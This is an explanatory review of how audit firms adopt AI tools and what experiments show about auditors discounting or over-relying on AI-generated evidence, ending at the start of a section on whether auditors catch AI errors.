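A company's managers prepare its accounts and often have reasons to make them look good, since bonuses, loans and the share price can depend on the figures. Investors and lenders therefore want an independent check. In a financial audit, an outside firm gathers evidence about the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement. A misstatement is a wrong or missing figure or disclosure, whether through fraud or error. It is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who use the accounts.

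An audit typically has four phases, according to *AI in auditing* (da Silva, Behr and colleagues, 2026). First, the firm decides whether to take on the client. Second, it plans the work and assesses where material misstatements are most likely. Third, it tests the client's controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment, and the client's transactions and balances. Finally, it weighs its findings and issues its opinion.

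Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach that opinion, such as invoices, letters from the company's bank and the auditor's own stock count. Auditors need enough of it, and it has to be relevant and reliable. Good evidence is hardest to find for accounting estimates, amounts that nobody can measure exactly when the accounts are due, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans. Management chooses the assumptions behind an estimate, so the auditor must apply professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically.

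Regulators then inspect a selection of audits. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest firms every year and must publish the results, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains. Inspectors mainly check whether the auditor did enough work to support the opinion, so a finding against the auditor doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects results from national regulators. In its *2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings* (2026), 35% of the inspected audits by the six largest networks of firms had at least one finding.

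According to *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko, 2022), much of what researchers know about new technology in auditing comes from internal audit. These findings may not apply to the outside auditors discussed here. Internal auditors check controls and operations for the company's board and management, don't give outside investors an opinion on the accounts, and have easier access to the company's data.

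### From whole ledgers to first drafts

Auditors have traditionally tested samples. If 100 of a company's million accounting entries are fraudulent, a random sample of 60 has about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Software can test every entry. An Italian auditor interviewed by Lugli and Bertacchini (2023), and quoted by da Silva and colleagues, described a program that finds every transaction booked overnight, on a public holiday or by someone who has left the company.

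That program follows fixed rules, whereas anomaly detection can learn what a company's entries normally look like and pick out those that don't fit. KPMG, for example, has a tool that scores millions of entries and flags the unusual ones, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). Somebody still has to decide what to do about the flagged entries, and if a program flags 0.5% of a million, there are 5,000 of them.

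Language models let auditors use algorithms to read documents. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes two invented but realistic tools. One helps with risk assessment by summarising board minutes and citing the passage behind each point. The other checks a company's sales contracts for features that make revenue easy to misstate, such as refunds or payments that depend on later events. It gives each contract a risk score, and the auditor tests those above a threshold.

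The second tool requires much more reliance than the first. With the first, the auditor must still read the minutes. With the second, nobody checks how the tool classified each contract, so the firm depends on testing the tool beforehand and on auditors noticing odd results. If the tool scores a risky contract too low, auditors might not examine it.

Algorithms can also help auditors challenge estimates. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) mentions a system at one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) that combines credit information about a bank's commercial loans with social media data to identify problem loans. An auditor could compare its results with the bank's own forecast of losses. Drafting is a simpler use. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They’re Using Generative AI* reports that some large American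 firms told the PCAOB that staff could use generative AI for first drafts of memos and presentations.

### What is already routine

Inspectors see the actual audit files, so their findings are a better guide to ordinary audits than firms' announcements. IFIAR's *Use of technology in audits* (2025) reports how often inspectors find automated tools in those files. "Automated tools" covers everything from simple data analysis to AI. The percentages below are shares of the 42 to 49 national regulators that answered each question, not shares of audits.

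| Area of the audit | Often saw tools, 2023 | Often saw tools, 2024 | Never saw tools, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of journal entries | 86% | 88% | 6% |
| Risk assessment | 49% | 55% | 13% |
| Testing of accounts such as revenue or stock | 51% | 55% | 13% |
| Testing of internal controls | 33% | 43% | 14% |
| IT applications and security settings | 33% | 39% | 22% |

Auditors routinely use computers to analyse journal entries, the individual records in a company's books. But most of the regulators' inspections found minimal use of AI in audits of public companies. Firms also had many tools but used only a small number of them on all or most audits.

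The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) gives a similar picture of the six largest British firms. They had used data analysis on journals and revenue for several years, and some had begun to apply machine learning to complete sets of transactions. Generative AI was limited to assistants such as chatbots. However, the firms supplied most of this information in 2024, and the technology changes quickly, so some of it may be out of date.

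Newer documents show that firms' use of AI has advanced, but not how far. In late 2025, the IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, held discussions with 243 auditors, regulators and others. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) lists current uses of AI, including anomaly detection, detailed testing of transactions and checking that the figures in financial statements agree with their sources. Participants expected a shift to agentic AI, which carries out several steps towards a goal with limited supervision. By March 2026, firms were adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace", according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). South African Accounting Academy's *IFIAR* (2026), a summary of a newer IFIAR report, also describes firms as increasingly building AI into their work.

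In a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals, reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026), 66% said their firm had AI in its strategy, in wide use for selected functions or in pilot projects. That figure would include respondents whose firm has AI in its strategy but no working tool, and a company that sells audit software sponsored the survey. None of the documents reviewed here reports how many audits used AI to produce evidence.

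Adoption is also weak evidence that auditors use the tools well. In IFIAR's 2024 survey, 31% of regulators reported cases in which auditors had not used a tool as intended. The most frequent findings about technology included misread results and problems with the extent of outlier testing. The 5,000 flagged entries raise the second of these problems. The British firms mostly tracked how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing, and the FRC found that none formally measured its effect on audit quality.

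### Why firms adopt AI, and what holds them back

Da Silva and colleagues reviewed 43 articles published between 1985 and 2024, most of them since 2020. The five drivers of AI adoption they found were efficiency, accuracy, continuous auditing (checking transactions as they happen instead of once a year), the ability to analyse very large datasets, and consistency. The six barriers were resistance to change, algorithm aversion, heuristics and biases, poor transparency, gaps in expertise and training, and complexity.

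The drivers are mostly benefits that people expect or report, much like the expected benefits in technology-acceptance models, and the list doesn't show that they cause firms to adopt AI. Da Silva and colleagues warn that their selection may favour enthusiastic accounts and miss failed projects. They dropped 58 of 101 eligible articles because of a journal ranking, and one researcher did the initial coding. The list of barriers also mixes obstacles to adopting AI with problems in how auditors rely on it. For example, "heuristics and biases" includes automation bias, which is a risk once auditors have a tool but does little to explain why a firm wouldn't buy one.

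One auditor interviewed by Samiolo and colleagues (2024) welcomed automated sample selection, saying that auditors who use their own judgment will pick the smallest sample they can. Another described emailing data to a mailbox and getting back a list of transactions to test, without being sure how the program chose them. The first auditor's reason for adopting AI and the second's difficulty with it both come from letting a program choose what to test.

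Barr-Pulliam and colleagues reviewed 54 articles from 2000 to 2021 and sorted the 36 research articles among them by person, task and environment. Person factors include the auditor's skills and attitude to data, task factors include complexity, and environment factors include clients, regulators and the firm. Their account of the environment partly fills a gap in the general reviews, which contain little about organisations. Auditing standards allowed data analysis but barely covered it, so firms feared that inspectors would object. Firms also worried that using it would increase their legal liability if an audit failed. Clients expected their auditors to use new technology and to charge less as a result. Smaller firms often had to buy ready-made tools, while larger ones could build their own.

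Incentives inside firms also affect adoption. Fedyk and colleagues interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest American firms between November 2021 and January 2022. Firms had up to 30 or 40 AI tools, developed them centrally and expected partners to use them on at least two or three clients. Use of AI also counted in performance evaluations. This gives partners a reason to use a tool whether or not it improves the audit. The partners saw training as the main obstacle, and one said that developing tools was easier than getting people to use them widely.

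### AI staff, corrected accounts and fees

Fedyk and colleagues also tried to measure what the investment achieved. Because firms don't publish their spending on AI, the researchers counted AI workers in the résumés of more than 310,000 employees at the 36 largest American audit firms. An employee qualified if their job description, patents, publications or awards involved AI. The share of AI workers rose from 0.08% of staff in 2010 to 0.37% in 2019.

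The study measured audit quality by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. When a firm's share of AI workers had risen by one standard deviation over the previous three years, its clients were 5.0% less likely to issue a restatement. Audit fees were 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three. The number of accounting employees was 7.1% lower after four years, with the reduction concentrated among junior staff (11.8%). Firms that invested more in AI may have hired fewer people rather than laid staff off, since the total accounting staff of the firms in the study grew from about 54,000 to 99,000 over the decade.

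The study is observational, and well-run firms may both hire AI specialists and do better audits. Several further tests make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Neither general technical skills, such as software engineering, nor the clients' own use of AI explained the result, and the association was stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013. But restatements include only the errors that someone found. The study also can't show whether individual auditors relied on the tools appropriately, and its data predate today's language models.

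More recent evidence is harder to interpret. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (TheCorporateCounsel.net, 2026) reports that EY's deficiency rate in American inspections fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, which the firm attributed to a $1 billion investment in talent and technology, including AI. Even if the audits did improve, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from training or changes in how staff spent their time. CLS Blue Sky Blog also suggests that American inspectors may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. Across the countries in IFIAR's survey, the share of inspected audits with findings barely changed, from 34% to 35%.

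### Why general findings may not carry over

The experiments in earlier sections mostly involved people who worked alone, for small stakes, on questions with known answers. But auditors rarely learn the right answer. A restatement may come years later or never, and inspectors examine only some audits. Even when a bank's loan losses become known, the economy may have changed so much that a large loss doesn't prove the original estimate was unreasonable. Auditors therefore have few chances to learn which of an aid's recommendations to reject.

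In an audit, an algorithm's advice often conflicts with the client's estimate, whereas in most experiments it conflicts with the participant's own first answer. Suppose a bank's managers expect loan losses of €30 million and the audit firm's model produces an estimate of €45 million. The managers know the borrowers better, but they may also want the lower figure, and their company pays the audit fee. An auditor who accepts a figure near €30 million might distrust the algorithm, find the managers persuasive or want to avoid a dispute. To identify algorithm aversion, researchers would have to compare this auditor with one who gets the same €45 million estimate from a human specialist.

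Auditors also have to document how they reached their conclusions. This is difficult if the evidence came from a program that nobody on the team can explain, and da Silva and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason for distrust. But having to document conclusions could also increase reliance, since a model's figure may be easier to defend on paper than a hunch. In the house-valuation experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues, people gave an algorithm more weight when reporting a value to outsiders than when making a decision for themselves, as long as they didn't know how accurate the algorithm was.

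More senior staff then review the work and may catch a junior colleague's uncritical use of a tool, but only if they know where to look. This is why IFIAR encourages firms to identify where generative AI has contributed to critical areas of an audit. Reviewers also need experience. One auditor interviewed by Samiolo and colleagues recalled learning to pick suspicious items by doing it for years, until "you just know". If AI takes over that work and firms hire fewer juniors, future reviewers may have less of the knowledge they need to question its output.

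Under the British guidance, the audit firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for audit quality, according to RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI*. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, lists among the liability risks both excessive reliance on automated conclusions and failure to follow up anomalies that AI has identified. An auditor who fails to follow up is in a similar position to the radiologists whom mock jurors judged more harshly when an AI had found the bleed they missed. An auditor who tests 60 entries and misses a fraud can point to the limits of sampling, but that defence is much weaker if the fraudulent entry was among 5,000 that the firm's software had flagged.

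## When do auditors discount evidence from AI?

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors identical evidence against a client's estimate, either from their firm's AI or from a human specialist. Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI, particularly if the client had based the estimate on relatively objective inputs.

### Estimates without a right answer

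The experiments on this question all use accounting estimates, such as the value of a patent, which depends on future sales. Several figures may therefore be defensible, which accountants call estimation uncertainty. A small change in an assumption can change the estimate substantially. For example, $10 million expected in ten years is worth $6.1 million today at a discount rate of 5% a year, but only $4.6 million at 8%.

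Holmstrom (2021), in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, explains that auditing standards offer three ways to test such a figure. Auditors can check the client's method and assumptions, look at what happened after the year-end, or work out an independent estimate. They mostly choose the first, and often rely too much on the client's evidence. An AI that produces independent estimates could help if auditors give its figures some weight.

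Auditors sometimes discount evidence from people too. American inspectors have found that auditors often fail to consider evidence from human valuation specialists that contradicts the client. An auditor who ignores evidence from an AI may therefore be treating it no worse than evidence from a colleague.

### A bank's loan losses

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the 2019 working paper behind the article by Commerford and colleagues, reports that the experiment's 170 participants were audit seniors at Big Four firms, with four years' experience on average. They imagined running the audit of a bank whose allowance for loan losses (the amount it sets aside for loans it may not recover) looked too low. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

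The dispute was about the value of the property that secured the loans. Prices had risen since the last valuations, and the bank had raised its estimates by more than the audit firm thought justified. Higher property values mean smaller losses when borrowers default.

Some auditors read that the firm's evidence came from its in-house valuation specialists, and others that it came from "Amadeus", the firm's AI system. Both groups also read that the source was reasonably accurate and that the firm approved of it. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In the more structured version, the bank applied published price indices uniformly. In the less structured version, its loan officers and credit analysts used their judgment. The bank reached the same values in both versions.

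Finally, the auditors proposed an adjustment. Proposing $28 million meant accepting the firm's evidence completely, and proposing nothing meant accepting the bank's figure.

| Source of the firm's evidence | Bank's method | Auditors included | Auditors excluded | Average adjustment | Share of $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | Less structured | 47 | 3 | $22.13 million | 79% |
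| Human specialists | More structured | 43 | 5 | $19.81 million | 71% |
| AI | Less structured | 45 | 9 | $19.94 million | 71% |
| AI | More structured | 35 | 12 | $11.20 million | 40% |

When the bank's method was more structured, auditors proposed $8.6 million less on average if the opposing evidence came from the AI. The source made no significant difference when the method was less structured. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about $10 million within groups, so some auditors must have moved much further towards the bank's figure than others.

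The structured method didn't deserve so much deference. The bank had used only the two indices most favourable to it, out of the three that the audit firm examined. A uniform procedure then applied that choice to every loan.

Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its method was structured, regardless of which source opposed it. But a higher opinion was associated with smaller adjustments only when the opposing source was the AI. Auditors seem to have judged the bank's evidence the same way in both cases but given it more weight against the AI. This explanation is less certain than the comparison of averages because the researchers did not assign these opinions.

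This result seems at odds with the experiment by Castelo and colleagues, in which people relied more on an algorithm after reading that stock prices depend on numerical indicators. In that experiment the task was presented as objective, whereas in the bank audit it was the client's evidence that was objective, which strengthened the client's case against the algorithm's evidence. The parallel is easier to see in the published article, which describes the client's inputs as objective or subjective, than in the working paper, which describes the client's method as more or less structured.

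### How firm is the result?

The exclusion of 29 auditors is a serious weakness. They had misidentified either the source of the firm's evidence or the bank's method. Excluding people who misread a case is defensible, but a quarter of the auditors who faced the AI and the structured method were excluded, compared with 6% to 17% in the other groups. If that version of the case was harder to follow, the auditors who remained may have differed from those in the other groups.

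The exclusions also affect the main statistical test of whether the source mattered more when the method was structured. The p-value is 0.02 without the 29 auditors, but rises to 0.16, which is not significant, when all 199 are included. Both tests are one-tailed, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction and so give half the usual p-value. The evidence that the discount depends on the client's method is therefore fragile.

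Auditors may also have had reasons for doubting the AI, despite the matching descriptions. They were more concerned about its expertise than about the human specialists', and they thought its evidence would be less likely to convince managers. The main result remained significant when the researchers adjusted for each of these opinions. The opinions are therefore less likely to explain the discount, though a single question with a seven-point scale can't capture everything an auditor might suspect about a new system.

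### More detail from the specialist

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested whether a fuller explanation would shrink the discount. In the study, 98 audit managers with about seven years' experience considered how much an insurance company should set aside for claims. The company expected people to travel 16% less than before the pandemic, which would mean fewer car accidents. The audit firm's specialist expected them to travel 10% less. The company had set aside $560 million and the specialist estimated $588 million, so the disputed amount was again $28 million.

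Every manager received a memo from a human specialist or an AI system. All the memos outlined the method and assumptions, and half also listed the specific factors behind the travel forecast.

| Average adjustment | Brief memo | Specific memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | $19.20 million | $15.74 million |
| AI | $12.76 million | $16.66 million |

With the brief memo, managers proposed $6.4 million less when the source was an AI. With the specific memo, the difference was under $1 million and could easily be due to chance. The first result supports the bank experiment's finding with more senior auditors and a different estimate. It also makes the discount more credible than the claim that the discount depends on the client's method.

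Commerford and Holman argue that auditors who get little detail use a simple cue, whether the source is human, while those who get more detail weigh the evidence itself. If so, the specific memo should make auditors rely more on the AI and less on the human specialist. Average reliance moved in those directions, but neither change was significant at the usual level, even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.10 and p = 0.13). Each group had only about 25 managers.

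In more general research, explanations often make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. This is another reason for caution, because this experiment had no version in which the specialist's evidence was poor. An auditor could at least check the memo's reasons, for example by comparing a claim about commuting with traffic figures.

### Letting auditors supply an input

People adopt a forecasting model more readily when they can adjust its output. Auditors could hardly be given the same freedom, because they could then move an independent estimate towards the client's. They could instead be allowed to choose an input to the system. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) studies how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI. It relates this to perceived control and to "locus of control", the extent to which people believe they determine what happens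 to them.

Holmstrom, one of the co-authors, had tested a similar idea in a dissertation. Senior auditors from two Big Four firms assessed how much a company should set aside for product warranties, using an independent estimate that was well above the company's own. Some saw the whole calculation in a spreadsheet. Others used a data analytics tool that ran a predictive model and showed only the inputs and the output. Within each group, some auditors specified an important input themselves, while the rest read that their team had already done so. The final estimate was the same for everyone.

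Auditors who specified the input felt more ownership of the estimate. But across the whole sample, neither specifying the input nor seeing the calculation changed how likely they thought the company's figure was to be wrong. The predicted pattern appeared only among auditors with experience of similar tasks. These auditors relied less on the estimate when the calculation was hidden, but only if somebody else had chosen the input.

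Holmstrom found this by dividing the sample after the main test had failed, so it needs further testing before it can justify redesigning software. It fits the general finding that people want some control and may be satisfied with a little. Giving auditors control over an input is also safer than giving them control over the result, though if they take the input from the client, the "independent" estimate will repeat the client's assumption.

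### Algorithms that learn

Auditors have reason to prefer static algorithms, whose rules stay fixed, because they are more predictable and easier to document than algorithms that learn from new data. But fixed rules may look inadequate when the future is hard to predict. Ulla and Commerford (2023) compared the two kinds in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, a study that *The Accounting Review* later published.

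In the first experiment, 100 auditors examined an oil and gas company's patent for drilling technology. The company had already reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system suggested reducing it by another $10.5 million. Auditors read that the system used either learning or static algorithms. They also saw four forecasts of natural gas prices, which were relevant to the patent's future sales. The forecasts either followed a steady path or fluctuated and diverged, but their average for each year was the same either way.

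In the second experiment, 145 people with business degrees, recruited online, acted as accounting managers and valued the patent themselves. They then saw an estimate from their company's system, which was always 20% below their own, and could revise their valuation.

| Experiment and measure | Uncertainty | Learning algorithm | Static algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, average adjustment | High | $6.59 million | $4.97 million |
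| Auditors, average adjustment | Low | $5.74 million | $6.73 million |
| Accounting managers, weight of advice | High | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Accounting managers, weight of advice | Low | 0.62 | 0.64 |

In both experiments, people relied more on the learning algorithm than on the static one when uncertainty was high, but the type of algorithm made no significant difference when uncertainty was low. Among the auditors, the difference under high uncertainty was only marginally significant (p = 0.06, one-tailed). Higher uncertainty also seemed to lower auditors' reliance on the static algorithm, whereas it raised managers' reliance on the learning one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that the managers, who had made their own estimates first, were reluctant to give them up unless the system seemed especially suited to the task.

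Only the description of the system differed; the algorithm's advice was the same whether or not it could learn. Ulla says in Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025) that the way a firm describes its system can significantly influence how people rely on it. That is useful to a firm with a good system, but describing a bad system as "learning" could also lead people to rely on it more. Neither experiment included a human specialist, so they can't show whether a learning algorithm would close the gap between AI and human evidence.

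### Auditors who feel weak in digital skills

Audit firms now praise skills in data analysis and AI, which many experienced auditors regard as their weakest. In *Coping with changing skill requirements*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025) predicted that these auditors would protect their self-regard by thinking less of advice that relied heavily on AI.

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026) reports two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands, conducted on paper and in person. Participants ranked their own skills and then wrote about either their strongest or their weakest. They were then given an audit case in which a client had proposed an aggressive discount rate, one that favoured its own figures. In every version of the case, a human valuation specialist pointed this out. The versions differed only in whether the specialist had relied more or less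 on AI.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied more on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in both cases. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice that relied more on AI.

The second experiment included a neutral group because writing about their weaknesses could itself have made auditors discount the AI-reliant advice. According to Moone (2026), in *Study*, the neutral group wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the advice more weight than this group did, so writing about strengths had an effect of its own.

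In research outside auditing, people who overrate their own ability rely too little on AI. In a study of auditors, participants relied less on AI after thinking about their weaknesses and more after thinking about their strengths. The two findings concern different kinds of confidence. An auditor can be too sure of a particular valuation and still feel that they are falling behind as the profession changes.

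Auditors also discounted evidence from a human specialist who had used AI. Many firms will probably introduce AI in this form, so putting a person between the system and the auditor may not be enough to prevent the discount. Peecher and colleagues suggest that firms combine training in new skills with recognition of old ones, and Moone reports that they would replace the word "upskilling" with "skill building". Their experiments tested a short writing exercise immediately before a case, so it is unclear whether a change of vocabulary would have the same effect over a whole busy season.

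### How clients respond to an auditor's AI

Auditors still have to persuade the client's managers to accept proposed changes to their accounts. The auditors in the bank experiment expected this to be harder with evidence from an AI. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie (2024) asked managers about this in *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence*.

Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment with 115 financial executives, 62% of whom were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. They considered a patent that an imaginary company had valued more highly than its auditor did. The company and the auditor had each used either human specialists or AI for their valuations. The executives then decided how much to reduce the patent's value.

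Executives whose company had used AI accepted a larger reduction in the patent's value when the auditor had used AI too. They moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure than when the auditor had relied on people, a difference of $1,045,391. If the company had not used AI, whether the auditor had used it made no difference to the adjustment.

Estep suggests in an article from Goizueta Business School that a company's use of AI signals to its managers that using AI is acceptable, which makes the auditor's figure seem more accurate. Because the researchers assigned the company's use of AI as part of the story, the result is good evidence that the signal matters. It isn't evidence that executives at companies that have long used AI are more receptive, since those companies may differ in many other ways.

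Auditors may therefore be too pessimistic about how clients respond to AI evidence. An auditor who reduces a proposed adjustment because they expect the client to reject evidence from AI could be giving up a correction that the client would have made. But these executives had no real bonus or share price at stake, and they didn't have to negotiate. In an accompanying survey, executives weren't opposed to auditors' use of AI, but they were unsure how it would directly benefit their companies and wanted people to remain responsible for the decisions.

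### Is the discount a mistake?

The experiment shows inconsistency but can't establish under-reliance, because nobody knows whether the bank's allowance was really $28 million too low. Two groups of auditors saw the same evidence with the same endorsement and reached different figures. If the AI and the human expert were equally accurate, at least one group gave its source the wrong weight, but it may have been the other group that erred, by deferring too much to the human expert. Commerford and Holman's managers gave the human specialist somewhat less weight once they saw the details, which hints at excessive deference but doesn't establish it.

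It is also not obvious that auditors should treat the sources as equally accurate. A firm's assurance about a new system has less experience behind it than the same assurance about a department that colleagues have used for years. A moderate, reasonable doubt about the AI can produce a sizeable discount. If an auditor thinks that the bank's figure and the specialists' figure are equally error-prone, unbiased and independent, the best compromise is halfway between them, an adjustment of $14 million. If the auditor thinks that the AI's typical error is one and a half times as large, the best compromise gives its figure a weight of 31%, and the adjustment falls to $8.6 million.

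This defence is weak because the bank's figure was probably biased. Its managers preferred not to make any adjustment and had picked the most favourable indices. The Dutch experiments were designed so that the client's discount rate was aggressive. Auditors in either position have good reason to lean towards their own firm's evidence, whether a person or an AI produced it. The smaller adjustments in these cases were therefore probably a lapse in professional scepticism.

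That conclusion depends on whether the evidence supports or contradicts the client. In all the experiments with auditors described here, evidence from the firm's specialist or system contradicted the client, so discounting it meant going easier on the client. If the AI had supported the client's figure, an auditor who distrusted it would have kept looking, and the same aversion would have made the audit stricter. None of these experiments tested that case.

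A firm can't tell from a single estimate whether its auditors are right to discount evidence from AI, but it can learn something from many. Auditors already compare clients' past estimates with what later happened, and a firm could do the same for its AI and its human specialists. If the AI's record over several hundred loans were as good as the specialists', routinely giving its estimates half as much weight would be hard to defend.

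### From invented systems to tools in daily use

Amadeus and the system that valued the drilling patent were both hypothetical. Only 4% of the seniors in the bank experiment had worked with AI on an audit. In Commerford and Holman's sample, 18 of the 98 managers had some experience with AI systems. The results held when the researchers accounted for experience, but 18 people across four groups are far too few to show how familiarity changes reliance.

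Auditors who use a system every week may grow comfortable with it, or they may lose faith in it after seeing it fail. Unlike participants in forecasting experiments, they may never see a clear outcome, so they are more likely to judge the system by whether reviewers accept its figures and whether it makes obvious mistakes, such as misreading a contract. Neither is a reliable sign of whether a ten-year forecast is accurate.

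The experiments also had participants read a fixed set of documents and give one answer. In practice, as Commerford and Holman point out, auditors could contact the specialist and ask for more. This may have given human specialists an advantage over older systems, but auditors can now question a language model about its assumptions too. Its answers might reduce the discount, as the specific memo appeared to, but a fluent answer could also persuade an auditor who should have stayed doubtful.

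The age of these studies also matters, because in general research, average aversion to algorithms was much weaker after 2020 than in the five years before. Ulla and Commerford tested their auditors in 2021, and the bank experiment is older still. However, Peecher and colleagues cite a recent Caseware survey in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. Auditors who hold this view may still use the tools' output.

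Researchers have begun to study working AI tools, but they often don't measure whether auditors discount the evidence these tools produce. Fabian and Ratzinger-Sakel surveyed experienced auditors at a German Big Four firm about an AI system for auditing management reports, and asked whether they thought it improved quality and efficiency. The system finds relevant passages in a report and links them to the legal disclosure requirements. Auditors review these suggestions, and can check a link by reading the passage. Even a very favourable opinion of this system would be weak evidence of how the same auditor would treat an AI's estimate of loan losses, which they can't check in the same way.

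## When might auditors rely on AI too much, and what do standards require?

In the discounting experiments, the AI contradicted the client, and auditors tended to give its evidence less weight than a person's. When an AI finds nothing wrong, auditors may instead rely on it too much, because accepting a clean result saves time and avoids an argument. The main theory of how professionals come to depend on such systems, the theory of technology dominance, predates today's AI. Arnold and Sutton published it in 1998, partly to explain why large professional firms had almost entirely abandoned the "intelligent systems" they had promoted a decade earlier as a way to share scarce expertise.

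### When the system dominates the decision

Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, restate the theory's eight propositions and try to explain them. They define reliance broadly, as taking a system's methods and outputs into account when making a decision. The first four propositions predict that beginners rely heavily on a system, and less as they gain experience. They also predict that experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, when they know the system well, and when it seems to approach the problem as an expert would (called "cognitive congruence").

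A system can dominate a decision when it has expertise its user lacks. Suppose a first-year auditor uses a system to assess a client's controls over payments. The auditor has to collect and interpret the information the system needs, and may get some of it wrong. If the system then gives an unreasonable answer, the auditor may not know enough to notice. Sutton and colleagues add that beginners put more effort into completing the system's steps than into the decision, and misjudge how much they know. Experts should make better decisions with a system that matches their expertise, provided that both contribute to the decision.

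The last two propositions concern the effects of long-term use. Experts who leave a task to the system get out of practice and gradually become as vulnerable as beginners, while beginners who only operate the system may never learn the task. If most of a profession works this way, its methods may stop improving.

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Less experienced people rely more | Novices relied on an aid much more than experts did |
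| Experienced people rely more on complex tasks, and on systems that are familiar and congruent | Supported by more than 100,000 credit assessments; two smaller studies could not test familiarity |
| Novices decide worse with a system more expert than they are | Supported in tax, insolvency and internal control work |
| Experts decide better with a matching system | Supported among insolvency professionals, but recent results are more doubtful |
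| Long use erodes skill | After a company dropped a tax-planning system, its staff could no longer do the task |
| Long use holds back the profession | Hard to test, since it concerns a whole profession over many years |

The study closest to auditing is an experiment by Seow (2011), which Sutton and colleagues describe. Novices looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Those whose system gave them more guidance missed more of the weaknesses it had not identified than novices who had to explore on their own. This is an omission error, the type of error that matters most in an audit.

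There is better evidence on how much people rely on AI than on how well they judge when to rely on it. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that most studies of the theory used experienced people who weren't really experts. When experienced people rely on AI less, that doesn't necessarily mean they have better judgment. The trained tutors described earlier relied on an AI less than other people did, but were no better at telling when it was right or wrong.

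The theory also leaves out the choice between a human adviser and an algorithm, because staff at professional firms usually get a system in place of a colleague rather than a choice between the two. This helps explain how over-reliance and algorithm aversion can exist in the same firm. An auditor may give an AI's valuation less weight than a specialist's and still accept whatever the firm's own software reports about a client's journal entries.

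### Losing a skill or never learning it

Some of the clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting abnormalities* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies found abnormalities less often without it than they had before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. These doctors also had the skill before they used AI, whereas junior auditors may start using the software before they have developed comparable skill.

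The main evidence on auditors themselves comes from interviews. In *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025) asked 14 people, including seven audit partners, about loss of skill, complacency and the "illusion of competence", in which people feel capable because the software makes a task easy. Most worked at or with the Big Four. The interviewees thought their firms had these risks under control because the firms limited AI to narrow tasks, trained junior staff and generally left its use optional. However, managers who chose not to use a tool had to explain why.

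Seethamraju and Hecimovic were more worried than the people they interviewed. They warn that auditors who depend on the tools may lose deeper expertise, that early-career auditors may overrate themselves, and that people who lose interest in mundane tasks may also lose the ability to do them. The interviews recorded opinions, so they can't establish whether any of this has happened. Only one of the 14 interviewees had the title of just "auditor". The rest were managers, partners, technology specialists and an official of a professional body, so the study provides little evidence from beginners, who are most at risk according to the theory.

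Earlier studies of junior auditors are less reassuring. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite Dowling and Leech (2014), who found that juniors using a restrictive system felt they were better auditors because it made their tasks easy to complete. Juniors interviewed by Stensjö (2020) admitted that they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. Neither study tested the juniors' skills, but together they suggest that only some juniors notice the gap in their knowledge.

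Explanations may be more useful for preserving skills than for catching errors. Arnold and colleagues (2023), also cited in the interview study, found that systems can limit the loss of skill among novices by providing explanations automatically, displaying expert knowledge visually and matching explanations to the user's level. Even an explanation that does little to expose a wrong answer might teach junior auditors something they can use in later audits.

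### Do auditors notice when an AI is wrong?

There is very little direct evidence on when auditors rely on AI too much. None of the experiments described here gave auditors wrong AI output and measured whether they caught it. The closest evidence involves data analytics and an error in the client's figures.

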